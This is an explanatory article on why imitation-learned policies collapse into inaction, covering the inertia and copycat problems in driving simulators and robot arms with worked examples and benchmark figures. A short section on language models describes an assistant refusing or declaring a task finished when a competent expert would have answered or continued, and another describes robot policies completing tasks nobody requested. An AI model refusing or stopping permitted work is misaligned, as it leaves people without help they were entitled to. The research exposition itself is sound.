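# Why learned policies collapse into inaction, and which remedies from imitation learning work

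## What does it mean for a learned policy to collapse into inaction?

Imitation learning trains a machine's controller to copy recordings of an expert at work. Researchers have used it to drive cars and move robot arms, and a closely related method teaches language models to follow instructions. Some of the resulting controllers stop and then fail to start again.

In the standard example, a car correctly stops at a red light, but when the light turns green and the road ahead is clear, it stays where it is until the test times out. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) described this behavior in a driving simulator in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* and called it the inertia problem. Nothing in the car has broken. Its controller may have driven well up to the junction, and may still score well when engineers compare its predictions with recorded driving.

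### Learning to act by copying

A policy is a function that maps what an agent observes to the action it takes. For the car in Codevilla and colleagues' experiments, the observation is a single camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command such as "take the next left", and the action is a setting of the car's controls. A demonstration is a recording of an expert doing the task, made up of pairs of what the sensors registered and what the expert did at the same moment. The expert in these experiments was a program with access to the simulator's exact map and the position of every other vehicle, and the simulator stored a pair every tenth of a second.

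Behavior cloning is the simplest way to turn demonstrations into a policy. It treats driving as a prediction problem, in which the policy has to predict the expert's action from the observation. Training chooses the policy's adjustable parameters, θ, to minimize the total error over all the recorded pairs:

minimize over θ: Σᵢ ℓ(π(oᵢ; θ), aᵢ)

Here oᵢ is the i-th observation, aᵢ is the expert's action, π(oᵢ; θ) is the policy's predicted action, and ℓ measures the gap between these actions. Codevilla and colleagues used the absolute difference. The formula has no term for whether the car arrives or for what happens after an action. It also gives every recorded moment the same weight, including those when the expert was sitting still.

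### Two ways of testing a policy

Engineers can test a cloned policy without letting it drive by measuring how well it predicts the expert's actions in demonstrations held out from training. The driving literature often calls this held-out evaluation offline or open-loop evaluation. In closed-loop evaluation, the policy acts, and its actions determine what it observes next. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) distinguishes the two methods by whether they score the policy on situations that the expert reached or on those that the policy's own actions lead to.

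Suppose the expert in the traffic light recording sets off one second after the light changes, and the policy wrongly predicts no throttle for that frame. In held-out evaluation, this counts as an error on only one frame, because the next frame comes from the recording, where the car is already rolling. In closed-loop evaluation, the next frame comes from the policy's own car, which has not moved.

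Covariate shift is a difference between the inputs seen in training and those met in use. A new camera can cause it for a program that sorts photographs, but a policy can also cause it without any outside change, because its actions affect its later inputs. In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) describe a car that takes its own previous action as an input. In the demonstrations, braking at one moment predicts braking at the next almost every time, so training favors that rule. On the road, one mistaken decision to brake becomes part of the next input, and the policy brakes again. The expert rarely made that mistake, so the demonstrations contain little information about how to recover from it.

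How far the two kinds of test diverge depends on the score used. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, ran 82 variants of a driving model in CARLA, the open-source simulator that most of this research uses. They compared offline errors with the Driving Score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for infractions. Two offline measures that earlier research had identified as good predictors had correlations of only 0.22 and 0.56 with the Driving Score, where 1 would be a perfect match.

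Newer offline scores, which estimate collisions and progress rather than distance from the expert's path, seem to predict closed-loop driving better. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.90 for one of them, although only eight methods had complete results. Low prediction error alone is still weak evidence of good driving. In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) adapted openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance model, for a closed-loop driving competition. Among the variants they tried, longer training on recorded driving gave the lowest open-loop error in its group but also added the most at-fault failures (collisions and departures from the road).

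### A definition that researchers can measure

A policy has collapsed into inaction when it keeps choosing the null action (doing nothing) for more than some threshold number of consecutive time steps, in situations where the expert would have chosen a different action. The null action depends on the task. For a car it is no throttle, and for a robot arm it is holding the joints where they are.

Published measures mostly specify how long the inaction must last, and they disagree about it. Codevilla and colleagues counted an episode as an inertia failure if the car stood still, with no attempt to use the throttle, for at least 8 seconds before the time limit. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) requires almost zero speed for at least 15 seconds. "Vehicle Blocked", one of the standard CARLA measures that Aich and colleagues list, applies only after more than 180 seconds without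 an action. A car that reaches a light 20 seconds before the time limit and never leaves is a failure by the first two standards but not by the third. Comparing inertia rates between papers therefore requires some care.

In robotics, the thresholds apply to joint movement or task progress. *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation* (Chen, Brakel and colleagues, 2025) defines idling as more than a set number of consecutive steps in which the joint positions change by less than a small threshold per step. In *CoachSI*, Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead count a robot as stalled when none of its subgoals (such as "the mug is in the cupboard") has changed status for 320 steps. To test whether such stalls last, they restored the simulator to stalled states and let the same policy continue under the same instruction, with fresh random seeds. In 97% of these continuations, the robot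 made no further progress within another 320 steps. That figure is probably inflated because the states came from runs that had already failed, but few of these robots were just slow.

The other half of the definition, that the expert would have acted, is harder to measure. After the policy has gone wrong, it may be in a situation that never appears in the demonstrations, so somebody has to judge what the expert would have done. A rough substitute is to check whether the time limit expired before the route was finished, but this would wrongly count a car trapped behind a stationary truck as a collapse into inaction.

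A few measures come closer by tying the car's behavior to the signal an expert would obey. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) reports how often policies passed an intersection while the light was green, which ranged from 30.6% to 66.3% depending on the training method. This figure is still ambiguous, because a policy could presumably score badly either by running red lights or by sitting through green ones.

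The definition describes behavior and leaves the cause open. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) examines 50 episodes in which a car remained stuck at a traffic light. In 56% of the cases where the light was green, the internal features the model attended to were most similar to features from scenes with a red light. From the outside, such a car looks the same as one that registered the green light but stayed still for some other reason.

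### Stillness that is not collapse

Stopping is sometimes the right action, but it becomes a failure when the policy never starts moving again. The expert program in Codevilla and colleagues' recordings brakes to a full stop whenever a pedestrian is less than five meters away, so a policy that does the same has copied it correctly. Chen and colleagues found that human demonstrators also pause briefly before difficult maneuvers such as a grasp, even in successful demonstrations, so a robot that pauses briefly there is following its training.

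A robot with no task to do should keep still, so a benchmark that always counts stillness as failure would miss policies that move when they shouldn't. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested six robot policies that take camera images and a written command as input, and gave them an empty instruction. An episode counted as a "non-start" only if the arm moved less than five centimeters, touched nothing and completed no task. All six policies moved in every episode, and five of them often completed a task that nobody had requested.

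A cautious policy differs from a collapsed one because it starts moving again after it stops. Codevilla and colleagues trained two models on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random seed. One tended to stop a lot, even when nothing threatened it, and ran out of time more often than the other. It also crashed into other vehicles less and finished more episodes. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* notes that inertia failures and collisions trade off against each other, since the extra throttle that gets a policy moving also raises its speed.

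Safety scores can fail to distinguish a careful car from a stationary one, because a stationary car rarely hits anything. In Gao and colleagues' tests on the HUGSIM simulator, the unmodified openpilot model had the best no-collision score of the seven systems they compared. It also had the lowest route-completion score, 0.217, because it often stalled short of the goal.

Some agents keep still because their objective rewards it. If a designer penalizes a car for coming near obstacles and rewards progress too little, stopping may be the best choice, and the fault lies with the objective. Gao and colleagues guarded against this when they added a penalty for passing too close to curbs and other vehicles. They set up the calculation so that the penalty could shift the planned path sideways but not shorten it, so the policy could not reduce the penalty by slowing down.

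Looking only at whether the agent moves can also miss failures. *Stuck in Place* (Lee, Lee and Choi, 2026) studied agents that push a block toward a target by planning with a learned model of the world. The agent mostly idled in its failed runs with one planning method, but with another it kept moving while the block stayed in place in 90 to 99% of the failures on three of the test settings. These agents plan rather than imitate, so their stalls are not evidence about behavior cloning, but the measurement problem is the same.

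A physical robot can stay still even while its policy is issuing commands. *STEP* (2026) describes arms whose successive commands differ too little to overcome the static friction in their joints. A careful experimenter therefore records the commands, the motion and the progress of the task separately.

Inaction is also different from inability. A robot that keeps reaching for a mug and missing has not collapsed into inaction, even if it never succeeds. The two policies that Tao and colleagues examined could perform most of the individual skills on request, but they stalled when a longer task required several in a row.

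### Language models as policies

A language model is also a policy in the sense used here. Its observation is the text so far, and its action is the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe this correspondence in *Large Language Model Post-Training* and point out that each chosen token becomes part of the next observation.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, selected to produce a particular behavior. In supervised fine-tuning, the examples are prompts paired with good answers, and training raises the probability of each token in those answers. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes this as behavior cloning on expert demonstrations. Supervised fine-tuning also has a gap between training and use. Nie (2026) observes in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* that the model is trained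 on text from a fixed dataset, but in use it continues text it wrote itself, including any mistakes.

Several of a language model's actions might count as doing nothing. A model that watches a video and comments on it can emit a silence token, a special output that means it says nothing at that moment. An assistant can refuse a request, and a model working through a long task can declare it finished and stop. Each of these actions is sometimes correct. For example, a good expert would also refuse to help with a serious crime. They may indicate inaction collapse only when a competent expert would have spoken, answered or carried on.

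Persistence is harder to apply to assistants than to driving. The car at the green light receives a new camera image ten times a second, and it stays stopped only if the policy fails on every one. An assistant that has just refused a request usually receives nothing more until the user writes again.

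## Why does accurate copying produce a policy that stays stopped?

A recording of a single red light shows the mechanism. Suppose the simulator stores ten frames a second, as it did for Codevilla and colleagues, and the expert waits for 20 seconds, which gives 200 frames with the car at rest. The expert's action is "stay" on the first 199 frames and "go" on the last, when the light turns green. The speed is still zero on the last frame because the throttle has not yet had time to move the car.

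Now train a policy whose only input is speed. It has 200 examples at speed zero, and one of them is a go, so the best estimate it can learn is

P(go | speed = 0) = 1/200 = 0.5%.

This estimate is accurate, but problems arise when the policy uses it to choose an action. If the policy always picks the most likely action, it stays stopped on every frame and never restarts. If it samples an action from the learned probabilities, it goes once in 200 frames on average. The car then waits an average of 20 seconds whatever the light shows, and has a 63% chance of setting off while the light is still red.

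Many driving policies output an amount of throttle instead of choosing between two actions, but they have the same problem. Suppose 0 is no throttle, 1 is the throttle the expert applied on the go frame, and c is the policy's output at speed zero. The total absolute error is 199c + (1 − c), or 1 + 198c, which is smallest when c is zero. The total squared error is 199c² + (1 − c)², which is smallest when c is 1/200. So training on absolute error gives no throttle, and training on squared error gives half a percent of what the expert used, which would hardly move a car. Codevilla and colleagues chose absolute error because earlier research had found that it tracked driving performance more closely.

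A policy that always stays is right on 199 of the 200 stopped frames, an accuracy of 99.5%. Recording more red lights doesn't help, because a thousand of them give 199,000 stay frames and 1,000 go frames, which is the same ratio. Codevilla and colleagues traced the inertia problem to this imbalance. In their training data, a stopped car was very likely to remain stopped, so the policy learned to associate low speed with no acceleration.

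### Adding a view of the light

Real policies also have a camera, so give this one a visual cue, some feature of the image that usually indicates a green light. Suppose it fires on 95% of go frames and on 5% of stay frames. When it fires, the odds of go against stay are

(1 × 0.95) / (199 × 0.05) = 0.95 / 9.95 ≈ 0.095,

which is a probability of about 9%. The policy has decent vision, the cue is telling it to go, and the likeliest action is still to stay. The reason is that stay frames are so common that even a 5% false alarm rate produces about ten false alarms per red light, against at most one correct signal. For go to become the likelier action, the cue would have to fire on fewer than 0.5% of stay frames, unless training gave the go frame more weight.

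Reading the light perfectly may not be enough either. If the expert takes one second to react, the recording contains ten frames in which the light is green and the action is still stay, followed by one in which the action is go. A policy that can't tell how long the light has been green can't distinguish these 11 frames, and go is the recorded action in only one of them, which is again 9%.

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, state the general rule. They call a frame a changepoint if the expert's action there is hard to predict from the expert's earlier actions. A policy that ignores the road and extrapolates from past actions makes errors only at changepoints. Training will therefore prefer it to a policy that drives well whenever

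error of the good policy on the recordings > share of changepoint frames.

For simplicity, each missed changepoint counts as an error of 1. At the red light, a policy that goes every time the cue fires is wrong on about 10 of the 200 frames, or 5%. A policy that always stays is wrong on 0.5%, one-tenth the error rate.

Wen and colleagues concede that the argument is not fully rigorous, because some other policy might both drive well and fit the recordings better than the shortcut does. The red light example also makes the "good" policy look better than it is. With a 5% false alarm rate on each frame, a car that moved whenever the cue fired would start about two seconds into the red light. The inequality does explain why a hard perception problem and a rare changepoint are such a bad combination. Codevilla and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a small eight-layer network on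 their driving data. It lacked the capacity for the more complex actions and fitted only the stretches where the expert stood still at traffic lights, while deeper networks did better.

### How one missed frame becomes a long wait

When the policy gets a frame wrong in a recording, the recording continues regardless. On the road, however, staying stopped keeps the car's speed at zero, which is the input that made the policy stay stopped.

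A Markov chain describes this loop. It is a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current state, and here the car needs just two states, stopped and moving. Let p be the probability that a stopped car goes on any given frame, and T the expected number of frames until it does. One frame always passes. After it, with probability 1 − p, the car is still stopped and faces the same expected wait as before. So

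T = 1 + (1 − p)T, which gives T = 1/p.

When p is 1/200, the expected wait is 200 frames, or the 20 seconds found above. The wait grows without limit as p shrinks, and when p is zero the stopped state is absorbing, meaning the car never leaves it.

The table applies this to the red light, assuming that the cue fires independently on each frame (95% of the time on green and 5% on red) and that a single "go" gets the car moving.

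| Policy at rest | Chance of go per frame on red | Chance of go per frame on green | Average wait once green | Chance of leaving during the red light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed only, random draw | 0.5% | 0.5% | 20 seconds | 63% |
| Speed and cue, random draw | 0.46% | 8.3% | 1.2 seconds | 60% |
| Likeliest action, with or without the cue | 0 | 0 | Never leaves | 0 |

In the second row, the car responds to the light but still runs most red ones, and even this partial improvement depends on the generous assumption that the cue fails independently on each frame. A stationary camera takes nearly the same picture ten times a second, so if glare hides the light on one frame, it will probably hide it on the next. At the other extreme, if the cue works throughout 95% of green lights and fails throughout the other 5%, most cars leave in about a second. But at the lights where it fails, the chance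 that the car goes is less than 0.03% per frame, and the average wait is over six minutes. The average wait across all the lights is then 20 seconds, the same as with no cue.

The chain also shows why a policy can drive well and still end up stuck. Let q be the probability that a moving car stops on any given frame. Over a long drive, the share of time the car spends stopped approaches q/(p + q). If the car stops once for every minute of driving, q is 1/600, and with p at 1/200 the car spends a quarter of its time stopped. If p is zero, the car never moves again after its first stop, which comes after one minute on average. The reason for a stop doesn't affect the calculation, so a policy that brakes by mistake on an open road enters the same state as one that brakes correctly for a light.

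Spencer and colleagues give the worst case for compounding errors of this kind. If a cloned policy errs on a fraction ε of steps, its total errors over T steps can grow as fast as T²ε, because a mistake at any step can cause errors at every later step. At the red light, the single wrong frame in the recording becomes 600 wrong frames if the test continues for another minute.

### Repeating the last action

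Speed matters in this example mainly because it reveals what the car has just been doing. A policy can get the same information from other inputs, and can use it to repeat actions other than staying stopped. In the copycat problem, a policy predicts the next action by repeating the previous one, which it reads from its inputs. Over the whole recording of the red light, including the drive away, a policy that only copies makes one mistake, predicting "stay" on the frame where the expert switches to "go". After that, the previous action is always "go", so its predictions are correct. On the road there is no expert to make the switch, so the car repeats its own last action and, as Wen and colleagues wrote in 2021, never moves. They treat the inertia problem as a special case of the copycat problem.

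The name comes from Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. They proposed that the problem arises under two conditions:

- The expert's successive actions are strongly correlated.
- The policy can easily recover the expert's past actions from its inputs.

Driving data meet the first condition. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* reports that 68.8% of successive actions were almost identical in the 100 hours of recordings that Codevilla and colleagues collected.

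The second condition can be met even if nobody supplies the past action directly. Spencer and colleagues distinguish two ways the action can reach the policy. A designer can include it among the inputs, often to keep the driving smooth, or the policy can receive it indirectly through its effect on the physical state. For example, a car that braked a moment ago is slower now, and two consecutive images show how far it has moved.

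*Resolving Copycat Problems* tests this second route with an intervention, which means deliberately changing an input to see what effect it has. The policy received the current camera image and the six before it, but no speed reading. The researchers took moments when the car was moving and the policy's output was to keep driving, and replaced the six earlier images with copies of the current one, so that the car seemed to be standing still. The policy's output changed to stopping in 40.9% of cases, although nothing in the scene required a stop. This is fairly direct evidence that the policy was inferring the car's motion from the images and continuing it.

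In a more recent case, *Aero-VPA*, Lee (2026) trained a policy to imitate an expert flying a simulated drone through forests. The policy's inputs included the last velocity command. Its median error on held-out frames was 0.02 meters per second, but it completed none of its 60 missions. Lee then replaced one input at a time with its value from another frame. Replacing the last command changed the policy's output by a median of 0.85 meters per second, while replacing the camera image or the goal changed it by 0.01. When Lee trained a policy without the last command, it copied the drone's measured velocity instead.

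If policies learn to copy their previous actions, their behavior should be more repetitive than the expert's. Wen and colleagues tested this in 2020 on six simulated bodies, including a one-legged hopper and a humanoid. They trained separate small networks to predict each of the expert's and the clone's actions from the previous nine. The clone was more predictable on all six bodies. Its prediction error was about 30% of the expert's on the Half-Cheetah, a two-legged runner, and under 3% on the humanoid. Some of the cloned Half-Cheetahs never started moving from rest. These results fit the copycat account but don't establish it on their own, since an agent that has frozen for any reason is also easy to predict.

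In the 2021 paper, Wen and colleagues trained one driving policy on single images and another on a short history of images, and gave both the car's speed. The policy with the history predicted the expert's actions better on ordinary frames, where the expert was just carrying on, but worse at changepoints, where the expert reacted to something. It completed 33.0% of the test routes, compared with 42.7% for the single-image policy.

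Researchers still regard the problem as open. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong et al., 2026) lists the inertia and copycat problems in a family that "remains a standing hazard of imitation learning", and notes that each instance has so far needed either its own fix or costly help from an expert during operation. Researchers also disagree about whether to call the cause causal confusion or covariate shift, but the arithmetic in the red-light example is the same under either name.

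### Four conditions for an inaction attractor

An inaction attractor is a situation that a policy enters by doing nothing and rarely leaves, because doing nothing recreates the inputs that call for doing nothing. The red light has four features that together produce one:

1. Inaction dominates the labels. When the car is at rest, the expert's recorded action is to stay on 199 frames out of 200.
2. Past inaction is visible in the input, whether as a speed of zero, a record of the last command or a run of identical images.
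3. Inaction recreates that input. A car that applies no throttle is still at speed zero on the next frame.
4. The cue for acting is weak or rare. The policy misreads the light too often, or the recordings contain too few examples of the expert responding to it.

The balance of the labels and the strength of the cue determine how likely the policy is to act on any one step. At the light, the labels contribute odds of 1 to 199 and the cue multiplies them by 19, which raises them to only about 1 to 10, so the policy is still unlikely to act. Because the policy can see its past inaction, and inaction tends to lead to more inaction, it faces the same low odds on every later step.

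A policy is less likely to stay stopped if any one of these features is missing. Lee's drone copied its last command as closely as the stalled cars did, but its expert was usually moving, so it mostly repeated movement, and it crashed in just over half of its missions. A car that stops on a steep downhill road and then applies neither throttle nor brake starts to roll. Its speed is no longer zero, so the policy's input again resembles the frames in which the expert was driving.

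## What have driving experiments measured?

The red-light example uses invented numbers, but driving experiments have produced real ones. The earliest experiments measured copying rather than inaction. In the mid-2000s, Muller and colleagues trained a network to steer an off-road robot from camera images, and it learned to copy past steering actions.

Wang and colleagues later made a cleaner comparison in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. They trained two policies with the same architecture on overhead images, and gave one of them the car's recent positions as well. The policy with the history had a lower prediction error on held-out driving, 0.834 against 0.989. But when it drove, it covered a distance of only 145, compared with 269 for the other policy, and needed more than twice as many interventions. It also averaged more collisions, 6.49 against 3.38, though these counts varied widely.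 *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) reproduces these results.

The collisions suggest that this policy drove badly rather than stalling. The experiment is good evidence that giving a policy access to its own past can make it better at prediction and worse at driving, but it doesn't measure inaction.

### The NoCrash benchmark

Codevilla and colleagues measured inaction with NoCrash, a benchmark they built in the CARLA simulator. NoCrash has two small towns. All the training data came from the first, which has 2.9 km of road, and the second was used only for testing. In each test condition, a policy attempts 25 trips on empty roads, 25 in regular traffic and 25 in dense traffic. The weather is either one of four types that appear in the training data or one of two that don't.

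A trip succeeds if the car reaches its goal within the time limit. A serious collision ends the trip, but running a red light does not. A car that stops permanently therefore fails by running out of time.

The researchers counted a run as an inertia failure if the car was at rest without throttle for at least 8 seconds before the timeout. This criterion misses a car that stalls for a minute and then recovers, and it could include a car that was correctly waiting at a red light when time ran out.

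The researchers had their expert program drive for more than 400 hours and filtered the recordings down to 100 hours of training data, which they named CARLA100. The dataset consists of 2,373 trips lasting one to five minutes each. They trained most of their policies on a 10-hour subset. To measure the effect of dataset size, they also trained policies on 2, 50 and 100 hours, repeating each training run four times with different random seeds.

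### More data and more stalled cars

The share of trips that ended in an inertia failure rose with the amount of training data. In most test conditions, the policies trained on 10 hours of data had the highest success rates.

The results are clearest on the empty roads, where there is no traffic to hit or wait for. The table compares a policy trained on 10 hours with one trained on 100.

| Test on empty roads | Success, 10 hours | Success, 100 hours | Timeouts, 10 hours | Timeouts, 100 hours |
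|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training town and weather | 97.3% | 96.3% | 1.3% | 2.3% |
| New weather only | 98.7% | 98.7% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| New town only | 66.0% | 72.3% | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| New town and new weather | 90.7% | 55.3% | 4.0% | 42.0% |

In the last row, training on ten times as much data lowered the policy's success rate by 35 percentage points, all because of timeouts. Collisions fell slightly. In regular traffic under the same conditions, timeouts rose from 6% to 28%. The other rows show that on empty roads, the larger dataset did harm only when both the town and the weather were new. It did no harm when only the weather was new, and it helped when only the town was new.

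In the new town and weather, the 100-hour policy stalled more than the 10-hour policy even though it obeyed traffic lights less, crossing 78% of them on red compared with 64%. Better obedience to the lights therefore doesn't explain the extra stalling there. In the training town and weather, the 100-hour policy did obey them better, crossing 27% on red compared with 47%.

The red-light arithmetic explains why more data wouldn't help, but not why it would hurt. Codevilla and colleagues attribute the harm to a lack of variety in the data, since the network overfits to common behaviors, which accumulate faster than rare ones. This is plausible for such a small town. Even at half the expert's cruising speed of 35 km/h, 10 hours of driving would cover every road about 60 times, so another 90 hours would add little new.

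The best amount of training data depended on the network's initial weights. The policies in the table started with weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. When the researchers started with random weights instead, 100 hours of data gave the highest success rates, so the advice to prefer 10 hours did not apply. Those rates were still below the best results with ImageNet weights and less data. Inertia failures became more common with more data under both starting points.

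### Predicting speed from the image

Codevilla and colleagues kept the speed input, although removing it is the obvious response, because a policy can't determine the car's speed from a single image, and so can't determine whether to accelerate or brake to reach a given speed.

Instead, they gave the network a second task. One part of the network turns the camera image into features, which go, along with the speed reading, to a branch that outputs the controls. In the new design, the features also go to a second branch, which has to predict the car's speed without the speed reading. Training penalizes errors on both tasks, so the image features have to capture whatever in the scene correlates with speed, such as free road ahead, a curve or the state of a traffic light. The hope is that the control branch will then use these cues and depend less on the speed reading.

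The next table shows the percentage of successful trips without and with the speed-prediction branch.

| Traffic | Training town and weather, without | Training town and weather, with | New town and weather, without | New town and weather, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 92 | 97 | 66 | 90 |
| Regular | 72 | 83 | 54 | 56 |
| Dense | 28 | 42 | 13 | 24 |

The biggest gain is on empty roads in the new town and weather. In regular traffic there, the two-point difference is no larger than the variation between repeated runs of the benchmark. The gain in dense traffic is bigger than in regular traffic but also noisy, with a standard deviation of 8 points on the higher figure.

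This comparison measures only success, so some of the improvement could come from better general perception and fewer collisions rather than less inertia. The researchers don't report how many of the extra successes were trips that would otherwise have stalled. They still saw inertia failures with the branch in place and say it is not a final solution. The 100-hour policy that timed out on 42% of its trips already had the branch.

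### The effect of the random seed

Codevilla and colleagues compared the two models that differed only in their random seed in dense traffic in the new town and weather. Both models had the speed branch and 10 hours of training data, but one was prone to crashing and the other to stopping. The crash-prone model was much more likely to apply strong throttle, so the seed had changed how readily the car moved.

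The researchers trained the same policy 12 times to estimate how much the random seed matters. Starting from ImageNet weights cut the variation in success rate from 23% to 4% on empty roads, but only from 42% to 38% in dense traffic. A stalling rate from a single trained model is therefore weak evidence about the training method, especially in traffic.

### Forcing a stuck car to creep forward

Another approach adds a hand-written rule without changing the policy. In *TransFuser*, Chitta, Prakash and colleagues (2022) trained a policy by imitation to plan the car's next few positions from camera images and LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light. If the car hasn't moved for 55 seconds, longer than they expected any red light to last, their controller overrides the plan and aims for 4 meters per second for 1.5 seconds. A safety check cancels the move if the LiDAR detects anything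 in a small area in front of the car.

Creeping moves the car forward six meters at most and doesn't retrain the policy. But it changes the car's speed and view, so the policy no longer receives the input that kept it still.

Chitta and colleagues tested the rule on 36 routes averaging 1.5 km, in the densest traffic CARLA allows. They tried it on their usual policy, which has no speed input, and on a version that has one. The infraction score in the table starts at 1 and falls with each collision or red light violation.

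| Speed input | Creeping rule | Route completed | Infraction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 78% | 0.63 |
| No | Yes | 92% | 0.62 |
| Yes | No | 64% | 0.65 |
| Yes | Yes | 86% | 0.52 |

The policy with a speed input completed less of its routes, which fits the usual account of the inertia problem. But the policy without one also gained 14 points from creeping, so it must have been getting stuck too. It could not have inferred its speed from successive images, because it received input from only one moment at a time. Chitta and colleagues suggest that an imbalance in the training data may be a key cause.

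This result complicates the second condition for an inaction attractor, that past inaction is visible in the input. A single image may be enough to show it, without a speed or a sequence of images. The expert is usually standing still when it is right at a stop line or close behind another car. The view from such a place could therefore make the policy stay, and the car keeps getting that view as long as it stays.

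The evidence that creeping helps is fairly strong. Among three separately trained copies of the usual policy with the creeping rule, the best and worst completed 92% and 91% of their routes, so a gap of 14 points is unlikely to be chance. The effect of the speed input is less certain because it was measured in a single training run. Creeping also seems to have made the speed-aware policy somewhat less safe, although a car that travels further has more opportunities to commit infractions.

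A safety rule can keep a car from moving. When Chitta and colleagues applied the LiDAR check all the time instead of only when the car was creeping, route completion on CARLA's official secret routes fell from 74% to 59%. They concluded that the check, which they had tuned on familiar maps, did not generalize to unfamiliar roads.

Creeping rules also make benchmark scores harder to interpret. A car that creeps after 55 seconds could stall at every junction without ever reaching the 180 seconds at which CARLA records "Vehicle Blocked". That measure also counts cars that are stuck for good reasons. In the main results from *TransFuser*, the rule-based expert was blocked 0.13 times per kilometer, slightly more often than the policy that imitated it.

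### Driving systems in 2025 and 2026

The best CARLA systems now finish most of their routes. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023) improved TransFuser until it was close to the expert on every type of infraction except collisions with other vehicles. *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) reports 98.8% route completion on an updated version of the same 36 routes, so permanent stalls must be rare. Its planner receives the exact positions of nearby objects from the simulator, which spares it the errors of a camera system.

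The problem still influences how people design these systems. Gerstenecker and colleagues left the car's current speed out of their planner's inputs because, in preliminary experiments, causal confusion hurt performance more than the speed reading helped. However, when they raised the speed limit in a scene with a crossing pedestrian, the planned stopping point moved closer to the pedestrian, they think because the planner inferred a higher speed from the higher limit. If the car is moving slowly, a planner that does this may stop braking or even accelerate.

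The researchers also had to prevent a standoff. In some CARLA scenarios, a pedestrian starts to cross only when the car comes near. If the planner stopped for a standing pedestrian, the car and the pedestrian would each wait for the other, so they show the planner only pedestrians who are already moving.

Other researchers have kept the speed input. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* describes an agent that receives the car's speed but also learns explicit stop and go information. The paper reports a "drastic decrease in inertia".

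Cars also get blocked when their policies are trained without imitation. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained policies by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes instead of matching an expert. The cars practiced in simulated traffic where the same policy drove the other moving vehicles. In CARLA, they became blocked in 17% of scenarios. Some met an oncoming vehicle while overtaking, and both vehicles braked and stayed stopped. Others stopped halfway through a tight turn that they had room to complete, perhaps because the training map had few turns like it. We therefore can't diagnose a fault in behavior cloning from a count of blocked vehicles alone.

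Several recent studies measure how much planners rely on the car's own motion. In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) removed the cameras from a planner and tested it on NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores a single four-second plan from a recorded moment. With only the car's velocity, its acceleration and a navigation command, the planner scored 72.9 out of 100, compared with 93.7 with cameras. If the recorded driver has already begun to brake, the car's motion reveals much of the correct plan. On Bench2Drive, a CARLA benchmark where every route begins with the car at rest, the same design succeeded on only 2.4% of routes without cameras, compared with 30.5% with them. These figures show what the planner can achieve without cameras, but they don't show whether it gets stuck, because a planner could rely heavily on the car's motion and still pull away from every light.

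Two studies of how planners use past motion or earlier plans also don't count cars that fail to restart. Zhou, Shi and Li (2025), in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, built a test from real driving data that pairs the same second of past motion with different destinations, so a planner can't succeed just by continuing what it was doing. Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Not All History Helps*, studied planners that reuse their own earlier plans, which can become outdated when the car brakes, stops or restarts. Their system had smaller path errors and fewer collisions when it used one earlier planning step than when it used two or four.

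The most direct recent evidence about restarting comes from recordings of real roads in *RedLight-VLA* (Sudhakar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026). They trained a driving policy built around a small language model and identified a failure in which a policy "stops well but cannot resume". Only about 2.8% of frames in their data show a stopped car that is about to pull away. The moment of launch is even rarer, because that figure counts every stopped frame with sustained acceleration in the following five seconds.

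Sudhakar and colleagues counted a false stop at a green light when the policy's predicted speed fell below 1 meter per second while the recorded driver kept going. This happened in 3.2% of eligible cases. After they changed the training to improve behavior at junctions, the policy overshot the stop line at red lights less often, but false stops at green lights rose to 3.9%. These results come from predictions on recorded drives, so they can't show how long a car would have stayed still after a false stop.

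## Why do robot arms stall in the middle of a task?

Robot arms often stall just before a difficult movement, such as closing the gripper around a glass, even though nothing is in their way. A stalled car, by contrast, usually sits at a junction or behind traffic, where the expert also had a visible reason to stop. Chen and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied the stalls in robot arms. Only some had the same cause as the inertia problem in cars.

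The researchers simulated nine tasks for a pair of robot arms, such as putting fruit in a bowl, placing a glass on a rack and inserting a peg. People controlled the arms remotely to record between 214 and 616 demonstrations of each task. The main policy received camera images and joint positions, and set a target for every joint 50 times a second. The researchers ran it 1,000 times on each task, for up to 50 seconds per run. They also tested a real arm with a three-fingered hand, which had to pick up a connector and fit it into a socket.

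### Idling in failed runs

To detect idling in simulation, Chen and colleagues compared the joint positions in each group of 20 steps with those in the next group. If the total change stayed below a threshold for eight time steps, they counted the arm as idle. On the real robot, they looked for nearly identical successive commands.

In simulation, 84.9% of the main policy's failed runs contained idling, and on the real connector task 90% did. The figure was only 22.3% for a diffusion policy, which produces actions by refining random noise in steps. Chen and colleagues think this kind of policy moves more consistently because it copes better when there are several good ways to proceed. The diffusion policy could still get stuck retrying one strategy that didn't work.

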